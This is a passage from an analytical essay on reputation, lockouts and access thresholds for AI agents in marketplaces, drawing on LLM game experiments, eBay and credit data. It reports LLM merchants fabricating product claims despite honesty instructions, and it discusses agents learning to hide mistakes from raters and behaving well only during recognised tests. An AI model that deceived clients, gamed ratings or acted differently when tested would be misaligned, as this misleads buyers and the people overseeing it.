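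In theory, all these arrangements can sustain full cooperation. The players defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against anyone who had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, which is the reverse of what Friedman and Resnick's model requires. If clients treated sellers this way, a good record would be worth less to a seller than no record.

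These results look much worse than those of Zhu and colleagues, but the experiments were different. Tewolde and colleagues mixed models from different developers, gave players lists of moves instead of written judgements, and made cooperation less profitable. The written judgements probably matter, because when Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a 0 or a 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had agreed what the digits meant. Several models did worse even with that agreement. A market for agents will have models from different developers and probably numerical scores, so Tewolde and colleagues' lower figures may be the better guide.

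### A reminder when the score falls

The experiment closest to ordinary commerce is in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Competing language-model merchants wrote product listings and could invent attributes such as "organic" or "fully waterproof". They invented attributes even when instructed to be honest. Under competitive pressure, the fabrication rate was 63 to 80 percent, depending on the model.

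The platform in this simulation can't check merchants' claims, so it relies only on complaints, some of them mistaken. It lowers a merchant's star rating when complaints exceed the level an honest merchant would get by accident, and a lower rating means fewer sales. In a comparison condition, the rating stays high whatever the merchant writes, so lying carries no rating penalty.

The penalty worked in two ways. It protected buyers by moving sales away from low-rated liars, a form of removal that would work even if no merchant changed its behaviour. The merchants also became more honest, but this depended on a short note added to a merchant's instructions after any round in which its rating fell. The note reminded the merchant to watch its rating and sales and to reconsider what might have hurt them. Just explaining the rating rule in the prompt did not produce the same self-correcting reasoning.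 A placebo note with the same timing showed that the merchants weren't just reacting to extra text.

An operator would have to install such a note, or at least allow it. An operator that earns more from false listings than it loses from poor ratings has no reason to do either.

### Earlier experiments

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), the researchers tested a system called RepuNet on 20 agents running GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent writes a description of its partner's reputation and of its own, with a number between −1 and 1. It can pass on gossip, and it decides whether to stay connected to the partner. Ren and colleagues ran each of three scenarios five times and measured cooperation over the final five rounds:

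| | Prisoner's dilemma | Joining an energy-saving scheme | Keeping an investment agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little, perhaps because about 90 percent of it was positive. The recorded reputations accounted for most of the effect, but it is hard to tell how. Cooperative agents formed clusters and removed defectors by cutting them off. The agents also had to keep assessing their own reputation, which may have deterred them from defecting or simply reminded them to behave well. Some agents were prosocial from the start, so the system didn't have to create cooperation among purely selfish agents.

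In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), agents played a donor game for ten generations. The more successful half of each generation survived, and new agents devised their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. According to a summary in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), cooperation increased among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o.

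The same selection rule therefore had opposite effects on different models. Selection favours the strategies that earn the most, so it removes cooperators when defectors earn more. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that selection may not be the cause, since the new strategies could have drifted in one direction as each generation rewrote them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* includes a neutral condition to check for such drift.

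### Whether clients act on what they know

Removal works only if clients stop hiring bad agents, and many clients will themselves be agents. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates a market in which sellers know better than buyers what the buyers need, as mechanics do. Repeated dealings did little to restrain dishonest sellers, because the language-model buyers didn't punish them. Among sellers with a preference for efficiency, reputation reduced overcharging and inadequate treatment but increased unnecessary treatment. Buyers may notice an unsolved problem more easily than unnecessary work.

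Clients can also punish too harshly. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a player that defected once and then cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) also found that GPT players rarely resumed cooperation after both had defected. The threat of lasting punishment strongly discourages a first defection, but an agent that has already defected has no reason to cooperate again. The same is true of an agent that makes one honest error, so its operator would do better to register a new name than to fix the agent.

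Other models behaved differently. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people usually do in the same game. In Jung and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 cooperated more often after its partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated. An operator can't assume that all clients will behave alike, and a cheat could look for the forgiving ones.

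Agents also tend to ignore context when they judge others. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) asked two language models to assess players, given the players' past behaviour. By default, both models approved of cooperation and disapproved of defection in nearly every context, including when the other players had bad reputations. Their judgements had the same flaw as Nowak and Sigmund's scoring rule.

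*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence. Chen put agents from fifteen OpenAI and three Claude models into about 4,400 small societies with arbitrary group labels. The agents favoured their own group because they had seen its members favour each other, but an individual's record could override this. They punished a misbehaving member by giving it less, but didn't punish the rest of its group. This is fair when the members are strangers who share only a label, but it would be a mistake when they are copies of one configuration.

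### Training an agent on its reputation

A bad score can't change a model's weights unless a developer uses it in training. Most operators build on somebody else's model and may be unable to train it. The model's developer could, but the result would depend on which consequences the training reward counts. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier research in which learning algorithms tended towards defection when trained separately on one-off dilemmas. If the reward covers one job at a time, an agent that gets away with cutting corners will learn to do it more often. It would learn honesty from its reputation only if the reward also counted the business it loses later.

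Even then, training would favour whatever raises the score, which includes hiding mistakes from raters as well as doing good work. METR's worry that a model could learn to avoid detection applies here. In-context deterrence is easier to inspect because the operator can read the prompt and sometimes the agent's reasoning, although that reasoning may not include everything that influenced the agent's choice.

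### What the games leave out

The points in these games are worth nothing outside them, and most of the agents care about points because they are instructed to. Zhu and colleagues tell each agent that it is "self-interested, far-sighted, rational" and, under the heading "Accountability Notice", that future agents will see the message about its choice. The prompt contains most of the premises of an argument for cooperating and protecting one's reputation, though it doesn't instruct the agent to do either. An agent instructed to extract revenue figures may never consider its reputation.

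The games are also short. Those by Tewolde and colleagues had an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round, so they lasted five rounds on average. The public-record test by Jung and colleagues had only one round, and its future opponents existed only in the prompt. The temptation is usually the same in every round, so the results don't show what an agent with a long clean record would do if a single theft were worth more than all its future work. Models may also recognise a standard game. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their models did best at the prisoner's dilemma partly because it appears so often in training data.

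### Deterrence without memory

Hu and colleagues are largely right that an agent without lasting memory can't learn from punishment. But a threat of punishment can deter an agent that has never been punished, if it knows about the threat when it acts. In the one-round test by Jung and colleagues, the players had no earlier rounds to remember, yet the public record made the reasoning models more cooperative.

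Zhu and colleagues tested the role of memory by removing each agent's store of reflections from earlier rounds while keeping the public messages. DeepSeek Reasoner still gave 100 percent of the time and o4-mini 97 percent, but Kimi and Qwen3 stopped giving entirely. Yang and colleagues also found that persistent memory made their merchants' restraint more stable. But memory alone wasn't enough in the experiments by Ren and colleagues, where cooperation collapsed among agents that could remember their own encounters but didn't have RepuNet.

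For the models that respond best, the public record can be stored outside the agent if somebody shows it to the agent at the right moment. That will usually be the operator, which has its own memory and money at stake. None of these experiments includes an operator that can rewrite the prompt, switch models or leave the market, so how operators would respond can only be inferred from their incentives.

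Suppose the data-analysis agent earns its operator $5,000 a month, and a bad score cuts that by 30 percent, or $1,500. A $4,000 repair would pay for itself in less than three months. But if the operator could register a new name and lose only two weeks' income during newcomer probation, the switch would cost $2,500. The unrepaired agent would eventually ruin the new record too, and a second new name would bring the total to $5,000. An operator that plans to stay in business should pay for the repair, while one that expects to leave before it needs a second new name saves $1,500 by switching names instead.

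## Why recovery after defection should be slow, and how slow

The operator in the last example compared the price of a repair with the price of a new name. Both depended on how long a bad score would keep reducing its income, and the platform controls that duration. Recovery time is how long an agent must behave well after a defection before it regains its former access.

Recovery should be slow mainly to deter defection. The operator has to lose more while its agent recovers than it gained by defecting. If a score only had to inform clients, recovery could be quicker. Hui and colleagues' eBay model usually identifies a seller's type within 25 transactions, so an agent that had really changed might be able to show it in about as many jobs.

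### Four designs that people call slow recovery

"Slow recovery" can mean at least four different things:

| Design | After one defection | How access returns |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-moving score | The score hardly falls | The agent may never lose it |
| Asymmetric score | The score falls steeply | Gradually, over many good jobs |
| Fixed lockout | High-value work stops at once | On a set date |
| Permanent mark | Every future client sees the defection | Never completely |

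A score that changes slowly also falls too slowly after a defection. With a memory factor φ of 0.99, an agent with a long clean record scores 0.990. Even if the platform counts one defection as ten, the score only falls to 0.901, so an agent that needs 0.90 for valuable work can steal once and still qualify.

An asymmetric score falls fast and rises slowly. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of simulated environments for training agents that partly cooperate and partly compete, scores trust this way, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trust takes about 60 steps of steady cooperation to climb from 0.20 to nearly 1, but only about 15 steps of steady defection to fall from 1 to almost 0. A single defection in an otherwise cooperative run erases 25 steps of gains within 5 steps. The designers chose these rates, so they are an example of the design and not evidence that it works.

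A fixed lockout is the easiest of the four designs to announce in advance, and it is easy to calculate what the operator loses. A permanent mark is the strongest threat, but an agent that already has one has nothing more to lose. Real systems mix the designs. American credit bureaus, for instance, show a bankruptcy for years and then delete it.

### Forty good jobs in two and a half minutes

The earlier example with φ = 0.95 used an asymmetric score, in which a defection that counted ten times took an agent from 0.955 to 0.645. After *k* good jobs,

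score = (21 − 0.95ᵏ) / (22 + 9 × 0.95ᵏ)

The score passes 0.90 on the fortieth good job. An agent doing a thousand jobs an hour reaches that point in under two and a half minutes.

The obvious response is to count the defection more heavily, but this hardly helps:

| Times the defection counts | Score just afterwards | Good jobs needed to reach 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.645 | 40 |
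| 100 | 0.165 | 85 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 130 |

Old evidence fades exponentially, so a penalty ten times heavier adds only about 45 jobs to this agent's recovery. A penalty 100 times heavier than the original delays its return by less than six minutes.

So a platform has to measure recovery in something the agent can't produce faster by working faster. One option is time, since running more copies doesn't make a week pass sooner. But waiting isn't evidence of better behaviour, because an agent could sit idle through the lockout and come back unchanged. The other option is value at risk, the total amount the agent could have taken during recovery but didn't. This is much better evidence, but somebody has to bear the risk, and an operator could fake it by secretly hiring its own agent. It seems sensible to require both a minimum time and a minimum amount of independently checked work.

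### How long a lockout has to last

Suppose an agent earns its operator 50 a week from honest work. One week it could instead take 1,000 by keeping a client's money and delivering nothing, a net gain of 950. If the platform catches the agent, a lockout limits it to low-value work worth 5 a week, so each week of lockout costs the operator 45.

Ignoring everything else, 22 weeks would be enough, because 22 × 45 is 990. But the operator takes the 950 now and pays for it later. As before, γ is the discount factor, here for one week. It covers ordinary impatience and also the chance that the operator will have left the market by then. A lockout of *T* weeks deters the theft if

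950 ≤ 45 × (γ + γ² + … + γᵀ) = 45 × γ(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this gives 24 weeks. If the platform catches only half of defections, the right-hand side halves and the lockout has to last 56 weeks. That is more than twice as long, because weeks in the distant future count for less. In general, if *G* is what the agent can take, *h* its honest income, *l* its income during a lockout and *d* the probability of detection, the condition is

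*G* − *h* ≤ *d*(*h* − *l*) × γ(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

The answer is very sensitive to γ:

| Discount factor per week | Lockout if the platform catches every defection | If it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 24 weeks | 56 weeks |
| 0.98 | 28 weeks | 98 weeks |
| 0.97 | 35 weeks | No length is enough |
| 0.90 | No length is enough | No length is enough |

At 0.90, even a permanent lockout costs the operator only 405 in today's terms, well short of 950. If impatience plays no part, 0.90 corresponds to a 10 percent chance of leaving each week, or an average stay of about ten weeks. An operator who expects the next model release to make their agent worthless might well plan for a stay that short. No lockout is long enough to deter such an operator at this level of temptation, so the platform has to reduce it. A permanent lockout would still deter the operator from taking up to 455.

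The 24-week figure is also a bare minimum. An operator that stole, waited out the lockout and stole again, forever, would earn a present value of 4,978, compared with 5,000 for permanent honesty. The difference is less than half a percent, and a real platform would be guessing at every number in the formula, so it would need a margin of safety. The example also holds the temptation at 1,000, although it can grow with reputation, as a later section explains.

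A platform could shorten the lockout by two weeks, to 22, by banning all work during it, because the agent would then lose 50 a week instead of 45. But the agent would have no way to show that it had improved, and saving two weeks doesn't justify that.

### When a new name is cheaper

Everything so far assumes that the agent waits out its lockout. Suppose its operator can instead register a new identity for 100, followed by eight weeks of newcomer probation during which the agent again earns 5 a week. Probation costs the operator 344 in present value, bringing the total cost of switching to 444. The operator would therefore wait out a ten-week lockout, which costs 426, but would switch identities to avoid an eleven-week lockout, which costs 466.

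From that point on, lengthening the lockout adds no deterrence. The effective penalty is whichever of the two options costs the defector less, so it stays at 444 for any lockout of 24 weeks or longer. To raise it to 950, the platform would have to extend probation to 22 weeks, which every honest newcomer would also have to serve, or raise the cost of an identity to about 606. Tying the record to the operator is better than either, for the reasons given in the discussion of cheap pseudonyms.

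eBay sellers behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed individual sellers' feedback histories over time and found that a seller was more likely to leave the lower his reputation was. An earlier version of the work, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2004), notes that such sellers may come back under a new identity. How many did is hard to know, because a new account had no visible link to the old one.

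Sellers also got negative ratings more often just before leaving than over their whole careers. Perhaps they had decided to leave and stopped bothering to be honest, or perhaps a run of complaints drove them out. In the first case, slow recovery would not have deterred them, since they weren't planning to rebuild their reputations.

### The first bad rating and the next one

In the same data, a seller's weekly sales went from growing by 5 percent to shrinking by 8 percent after his first negative rating. If that decline lasted ten weeks, he would lose more than half his sales. Further negative ratings arrived 25 percent faster than the first and did much less damage.

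There are three possible reasons why further negatives arrive faster after the first. A seller whose record is spoilt has less to protect and may take less care. Buyers may be readier to complain about someone who already has a complaint. The sellers who got a first negative may also have been worse than they looked. Cabral and Hortaçsu's summary figures fit all three explanations.

A penalty that falls almost entirely on the first offence does little to deter a second. An agent in the third week of a 24-week lockout has already lost its valuable work, so if another defection carries no further penalty, it might as well cheat on the small jobs it still has. A platform can avoid this by restarting the clock after each new defection. An agent that defects after 23 weeks then loses the 23 weeks it has already waited.

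### What a long lockout does to honest agents

The argument so far favours severity, up to the point where operators change names. But it treats every mark as deserved. Suppose the platform wrongly marks an honest agent in 1 percent of the weeks it works, because a client lied or an automated judge misread a file. The agent then works for 100 weeks on average before a wrongful mark, and spends the next *T* weeks in a lockout. The share of its time that it spends excluded is

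*T* / (100 + *T*)

With a 24-week lockout, that is about 19 percent. With 56 weeks it is 36 percent, and with 100 weeks it is half.

Wrongful marks also weaken the deterrent that the lockout was meant to provide. A good record is worth less to an agent that will probably lose it by accident anyway, and honesty no longer guarantees that it will avoid a lockout. To include both effects, write *A* for (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), the discounted number of weeks in a lockout. The condition becomes

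950 ≤ (*d* − 0.01) × γ × 45*A* / (1 + 0.01γ*A*)

where *d* − 0.01 is how much defecting raises the chance of a mark. With γ = 0.99, the results are:

| Defections the platform catches | Lockout if no marks are wrongful | Lockout with 1 percent wrongful marks | Share of time honest agents are excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24 weeks | 32 weeks | 24 percent |
| Half | 56 weeks | 144 weeks | 59 percent |

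In the bottom row, honest agents spend most of their time in lockouts for things they didn't do. A platform with such poor evidence should improve it before using long lockouts to deter a theft of this size, or else not let agents handle that much money.

### Dellarocas on punishing accidents

*Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (Dellarocas, 2003) showed that some of this loss is unavoidable, using a model of sellers on a site like eBay. A seller can save an amount *c* by cutting corners after the buyer has paid. The buyer sees whether the result is good but not how hard the seller tried. A sale goes wrong with probability α even if the seller makes an effort, and with a higher probability β if she doesn't.

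Effort costs *c* and reduces the chance of a bad rating by β − α. It is therefore worth making only if a bad rating costs the seller at least *c*/(β − α) in future income. An honest seller still gets a bad rating with probability α, so honesty costs her, on average,

α*c*/(β − α) per sale

Buyers have to penalise a seller even if they are fairly sure her failure was an accident. If they didn't, a seller who had cut corners would escape the penalty too.

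An honest seller loses more when ratings are worse at separating effort from neglect. Suppose effort costs $10 per sale. If careful sales go wrong 1 percent of the time and careless ones 99 percent, a bad rating has to cost the seller $10.20 to make effort worthwhile, and an honest seller loses about 10 cents per sale on average. If careful sales go wrong 10 percent of the time and careless ones 50 percent, a bad rating has to cost $25, and the honest seller loses $2.50 per sale, a quarter of the cost of effort. Many jobs for AI agents are probably closer to the second case, since careful agents fail quite often and careless ones often succeed.

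False ratings can hurt honest sellers much more than missing ratings do. With the same starting rates of 1 and 99 percent, the honest seller's loss rises from 10 cents to 67 cents per sale if 5 percent of buyers report the opposite of what happened. If instead half of all dissatisfied buyers say nothing, and the platform counts silence as a good rating, each bad rating has to cost twice as much. But honest sellers then get half as many bad ratings for their accidents, so their average loss stays at 10 cents. The result for lockouts was much worse because, in that example, the platform missed half of the defections but made just as many wrongful marks.

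Dellarocas also found that a site showing only a seller's latest rating can sustain as much honest trade as one showing her entire history. A bad rating has to cost her the same amount in total either way, and a longer memory only spreads that cost over more sales. If sellers can change names freely, showing only the latest rating is better, because newcomers then have to start with the worst possible record. Starting with 30 bad ratings costs them 30 times as much as starting with one.

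The case for a 24-week lockout still holds despite this, because Dellarocas's sellers face a smaller temptation. They save only one job's effort by shirking, and even then they need a healthy margin on each sale to stay honest. An agent that can take 20 weeks' income at once needs a far larger penalty. His buyers also know what sellers are capable of, so they learn nothing about ability from past ratings. Clients of an unfamiliar agent don't know this, so a long record still helps them judge its ability.

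Updating reputations less often may also help. *How Often Should Reputation Mechanisms Update a Trader's Reputation Profile?* (Dellarocas, 2006) compares publishing each noisy rating as it arrives with updating the public profile only periodically. Periodic updates let the platform judge a batch of jobs together, so one accident among fifty good jobs doesn't trigger a penalty. But they also leave clients exposed until the next update, which rules them out for an agent that may be stealing.

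### When a bad record expires

Consumer credit is the best-documented case of a market where bad records are deleted on a schedule. In the United States, credit bureaus must delete a personal bankruptcy from a credit report after ten years. *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (Musto, 2004) studies what happened after the deletion, using the credit reports of about 44,000 people with a past bankruptcy and 20,000 without one. The deletion date does not depend on how someone has been behaving, so a sudden change at that point is almost certainly due to the deletion.

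People whose records were otherwise good gained the most. Those whose credit scores had been between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the population moved past another 19 percent of people, and their bank card limits rose by about $1,800 on average. Those in the bottom tenth hardly gained, presumably because their reports contained many other negative entries.

The improvement didn't last. In a smaller group of only 96 people, whom Musto could follow month by month, it disappeared within a year, and by 18 months scores were lower than the original ones predicted. The larger group showed the same reversal. About three years after the study began, people whose flag had been removed owed about $8,200 more than their earlier debts and scores predicted, and they were more likely to be behind on their payments.

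So a ten-year-old mark still contained useful information, and lenders who could no longer see it lent too much. The extra credit may have caused some of the trouble by letting people borrow more than they could manage. That possibility is a reason for an agent platform not to restore full access on a single date. An agent that goes overnight from handling 5 a week to handling thousands is most tempted to defect just when the platform knows least about it. Restoring access in stages, with a small increase after each clean period, would avoid the jump.

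Many bankruptcies result from illness or unemployment rather than defection, so bankruptcy records mix people who abused credit with people who had bad luck. Agent records will contain the same mixture, which makes the comparison fair. Musto adds that an expiry date on the bankruptcy flag can affect incentives in both directions. People may borrow carefully for years to have an attractive record when the flag disappears, but the prospect of a clean report also makes bankruptcy less frightening.

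Later work suggests that forgetting past bankruptcies can be fairly cheap. *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* (2022) found that, for car loans, deleting a bankruptcy from a borrower's record raised credit scores by 17 points, lowered interest rates by about 0.23 percentage points and increased borrowing by only $18. The deletions transferred about $19 million a year to people with past bankruptcies, at a cost to society of roughly $598,000, or about 3 cents per dollar transferred. But an agent with access to a client's bank account is a worse risk than a car loan, because a car is a limited, visible purchase that the lender can usually repossess.

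Deleting bad records may help the people who had them at the expense of people who never did. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports that people whose negative public records were deleted got 6 percent higher card limits, and their card debt rose by as much. Total credit did not change significantly. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted from groups in which the records had been common to groups in which they had been rare. Apparently, lenders who couldn't see who had a bad record became more cautious about everyone in the groups where such records had been common. If a platform deleted records of old defections by data-analysis agents, clients might likewise become warier of all data-analysis agents, including the honest ones.

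A mark can also predict behaviour in one area but not in another. *Bad Credit No Problem* found that removing a bankruptcy flag led to a large increase in credit limits but had no effect on employment or earnings, and the estimate for employment was precise. The hidden flags predicted trouble with credit but not how people did at work. A platform could therefore limit each penalty to the kind of work that the defection bears on. An agent that kept a client's payment shouldn't handle money for a while, but it could go on proofreading. Someone would have to check that the defection is unrelated to how well the agent proofreads, and the lockout would have to last longer, because the agent would lose less income each week.

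### Rewarding good behaviour after a fall

An asymmetric score can be asymmetric in another way. It can punish agents with good records heavily and let agents with bad records climb quickly. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, simulated 40,000 agents on a grid, each playing the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and learning from the results. Reputation ran from 0 to 100. In one version, it changed as follows:

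| Reputation before the move | If the agent cooperates | If it defects |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | +3 | −1 |
| 50 or above | +1 | −3 |

Agents cooperated more under rules of this kind than when every change was one point. Raising the 3 further increased cooperation by smaller and smaller amounts. Cooperation fell when Li and colleagues reversed the asymmetry, so that agents with bad reputations gained less than a point by cooperating and agents with good ones lost less than a point by defecting.

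This is weaker evidence against slow recovery than it seems. The two changes always came together, so either quick forgiveness or harsh punishment of well-reputed defectors could explain the result. The agents also valued reputation for its own sake. In most runs it made up 60 percent of what they were trying to maximise, whereas a real operator wants a good score only for the income it brings. And as the asymmetry grew, agents that had just defected became less likely to switch to cooperation. The population split into cooperators with good reputations and defectors with bad ones, which is useful to clients but doesn't mean that defectors reformed.

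The rule would also be easy to exploit. An agent below 50 that alternates between cooperating and defecting gains 3 points and loses 1, so it climbs 2 points every two rounds while defecting half the time. Above 50, it would lose 2 points with the same pattern, so its score would hover around the threshold indefinitely. Quick gains are safe only if another defection during recovery removes more points than the good behaviour added, which is another reason to restart the clock.

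The idea behind the rule still has merit, because an agent with a very low score needs a reason to behave well now, and a reward 24 weeks away may not be enough. A staged return gives it a small reward every few weeks while keeping the full recovery slow.

### Waiting or repairing

A lockout treats an operator that spends 24 weeks finding and fixing a fault the same as one that does nothing. The alternative is to readmit the agent once its operator has explained what went wrong, changed the configuration, and had an independent tester confirm that the fault is gone.

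If the cause was an honest error, this is better than waiting. Suppose the data-analysis agent copied client tables because of a badly worded prompt. The operator rewrites the prompt and the configuration's record restarts. Under the cautious scoring rule from earlier, the new version reaches a lower bound of 0.90 after 28 clean jobs, which a tester could run in an afternoon. Another five months of waiting would protect nobody. The operator would also have a reason to report the fault promptly, which it wouldn't have if every admission led to a long lockout.

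A deliberate defection is different, because there may be nothing in the configuration to repair. Suppose an operator told its agent to keep a client's money. The operator can delete that instruction so that the agent passes every test, then put it back the following week.

Repair is also too cheap to deter theft. If the tests take four weeks and cost 200, the operator loses about 376 in total but gains 950 from the theft. If the platform also makes it return the stolen 1,000, its loss rises to about 1,376, which is enough to deter theft if the platform catches every case. If the platform catches only half, the expected loss falls to 688 and stealing is profitable again. To deter theft then, the platform would have to make the operator return more than it took, or impose a waiting period as well.

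An agent that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. Testers checking a repair should therefore hide the original temptation among ordinary jobs, and keep doing so for some time after the agent returns.

A platform that keeps separate records for the configuration and the operator could also give each its own recovery period. The configuration's period would be measured in checked jobs and end when there is enough evidence that the current version works. The operator's would be measured in weeks and start only when somebody has established that a defection was deliberate. An honest error would start only the configuration's period, while a theft would start both. Replacing the model after a theft would then restart the configuration's record without shortening the operator's lockout.

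In many cases, nobody can tell whether the operator intended theft or made an error. Treating all these cases as theft would exclude honest operators much of the time, but treating them all as errors would let thieves return after an afternoon of tests. A short lockout in every such case is a reasonable compromise, but it protects only small jobs. With the figures used here, an eight-week lockout costs the operator 344, so even if the platform catches every theft, the lockout deters theft only when the agent can take no more than 394.

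## Reputation thresholds for high-value services

To protect larger sums than a short lockout can, a platform can punish defections harder, or it can use access thresholds to limit how much each agent is able to take. There are three common ways to build such thresholds:

| Design | What a better record opens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single gate | All high-value work at once | An agent just short of the line gets the same treatment as the worst one |
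| Tiers | One class of work after another | Someone has to set several lines, and each can be wrong |
| Rising exposure cap | A larger total value at one time | Someone has to add up everything that clients have entrusted to the operator |

Suppose the data-analysis agent has completed 27 clean jobs, and the platform requires a lower bound of 0.90, which takes 28 clean jobs to reach. With a single threshold, the agent is limited to the same work as a newcomer until it completes one more job, after which it can handle a client's payments. With tiers, it would already have access to some mid-value work. With a rising exposure cap, the 28th job would raise its limit by a few dollars.

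### How often a gate is wrong

Suppose a gate requires 90 percent success over 20 tasks, so an agent passes with at most two failures. If its true success rate is *p* and the tasks are independent, it passes with probability

*p*²⁰ + 20*p*¹⁹(1 − *p*) + 190*p*¹⁸(1 − *p*)²

The three terms are the chances of zero, one and two failures. For an agent that succeeds 85 percent of the time, they are 0.039, 0.137 and 0.229. The gate therefore lets in about 40 percent of the agents at that level, although their true rate is below the line. A stricter gate lets in fewer, but it also turns away more good agents:

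| Gate | Agents at 97 percent that it rejects | Agents at 85 percent that it admits |
|---|---|---|
| 18 out of 20 | 2% | 40% |
| 19 out of 20 | 12% | 18% |
| 20 out of 20 | 46% | 4% |
| 180 out of 200 | Almost none | 3% |

In this case, a longer record helps the platform much more than a higher threshold. With only 20 tasks, the platform can keep out the weaker agents only by requiring a perfect record, which nearly half of the good agents won't have. With 200 tasks, it can keep the threshold at 90 percent while admitting few weaker agents and rejecting few good ones.

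These error rates also understate the problem if most applicants are weak. If four out of five applicants succeed at 85 percent of tasks and the rest at 97 percent, about 62 percent of the agents that pass the 20-task gate are weak. After 200 tasks, the share is about a tenth. Retries make the problem worse, because a weak agent that can start a fresh 20-task record after each failure has a 79 percent chance of passing within three attempts.

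Running 200 tasks takes little work with filings that the platform has already checked, but a lot of work when an auditor has to read the access logs for each one. Even then, the gate measures only ability, not what the operator would do with 20,000 of a client's money.

### The most that reputation can secure

The lockout calculation can be turned round to find the largest sum that a platform can safely let an agent hold. Take an agent that earns its operator 50 per period from honest work, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. The worst that reputation can do is to exclude it permanently, starting next period. If *G* is what it can take and *h* is its honest income, defecting doesn't pay as long as

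*G* − *h* ≤ *h*(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = *h*γ/(1 − γ)

which simplifies to

*G* ≤ *h*/(1 − γ) = 50/0.01 = 5,000

So 5,000 is the exposure cap for this agent. Reputation alone can't secure a larger single task, however good the agent's record is, because the operator has no more future income to lose. Less favourable assumptions bring the cap down quickly:

| Situation | Exposure cap |
|---|---|
| Permanent exclusion, and the platform catches every defection | 5,000 |
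| The platform catches half | 2,525 |
| It catches all, but γ is 0.97 | 1,667 |
| It catches all, but the operator can earn 40 per period elsewhere | 1,040 |
| It catches all, but a new name costs only 444 in fees and lost income | 494 |

The figure of 50 has to be profit. If half of it pays for computing that the operator could stop buying, the cap is 2,500 instead of 5,000.

A stake can cover larger tasks than reputation alone. If the platform catches every defection, a task worth 20,000 needs a stake of at least 15,000 on top of the agent's reputation. If it catches half, the stake has to be 34,950, more than the task itself is worth, because an operator whose agent defects would keep the stake half of the time. Good detection is therefore worth paying for even when stakes are available.

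The cap also has to apply to the total the operator holds at one time. Otherwise, if ten clients each entrust 5,000 to the same agent in the same week, it can take 50,000 and lose only 5,000. Clients cannot see each other's contracts, so only the platform can enforce a total cap, and only for work that goes through it.

Clients can also divide a large job so that an agent with a small cap can do it. An agent with a cap of 5,000 can do a job worth 20,000 in five parts of 4,000, if the client checks and settles each part before releasing the next. This works for payments but not for confidential data, because nobody can take back a database once an agent has copied it.

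### Moving the line up

Marketplaces have changed their thresholds, which gives some evidence of how a threshold affects the sellers above and below it. In September 2009, eBay replaced its "Powerseller" badge with a stricter one, "eBay Top Rated Seller". Powersellers needed 98 percent positive feedback and a minimum volume of sales. The new badge also required at least 100 transactions and $3,000 in sales over the previous 12 months. It allowed at most two low ratings or complaints, or a rate below 0.5 percent of sales. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10 percent to about 4 percent.

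In *Raising the Bar*, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) compared eBay's roughly 400 product categories, some of which were affected much more than others by new badge criteria. The share of badged sellers who failed the criteria ranged from under 10 percent in some categories to as much as half in others. If the badge mattered, the categories where more sellers failed should have changed more.

In those categories, more new sellers arrived during the first six months, and they were better on average. The increase in numbers faded, but the increase in quality lasted through the first year. A simple model by Hui, Saeedi and colleagues explains why. Buyers assume that sellers who lack an easily earned badge are bad. If the badge becomes harder to get, decent sellers lose it too, so buyers think better of unbadged sellers in general. That helps the best and worst sellers and hurts those in the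 middle. As the model predicts, quality rose significantly among the top fifth of new sellers, but the predicted fall at the bottom wasn't statistically significant.

Few established sellers tried harder, and in the first six months the clear improvement was among those who had lost the badge and regained it within three months. As expected, sellers who kept the badge charged about 2.7 percent more after three months than sellers who never had one, and those who lost it charged about 3.3 percent less. A rough estimate from auction bids suggests that buyers gained about 2 percent overall. The stricter standard does not account for all of this, because eBay also began to place top-rated sellers higher in its search results.

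A hard threshold would shut out agents that fall below it, whereas eBay sellers without a badge could still sell at a lower price. Mid-ranked agents would therefore lose more than their eBay counterparts did. Whether the threshold is worth that loss depends on the work. According to the American Economic Association's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), buyers gained mainly in categories with more complaints. Hui told the association that a ride-hailing service might do better to lower its threshold, since passengers need an adequate driver more than a superb one. By the same reasoning, a platform could set a low threshold for proofreading and a high one for payments.

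### Warnings before exclusion

Ride-hailing platforms do exclude people. Athey, Castillo and Chandar (2019), in *Service Quality in the Gig Economy*, describe the steps that Uber used in Chicago in 2017. A driver moved to the next step only if the average rating of both the last 50 and the last 500 trips was below the limit:

| Step | Limit | Rated trips needed |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 4.6 | 25 since starting |
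| Second warning | 4.5 | 25 more |
| Temporary exclusion, then a training course | 4.4 | 25 more |
| Third warning | 4.4 | 25 after returning |
| Permanent exclusion | 4.4 | 25 more |

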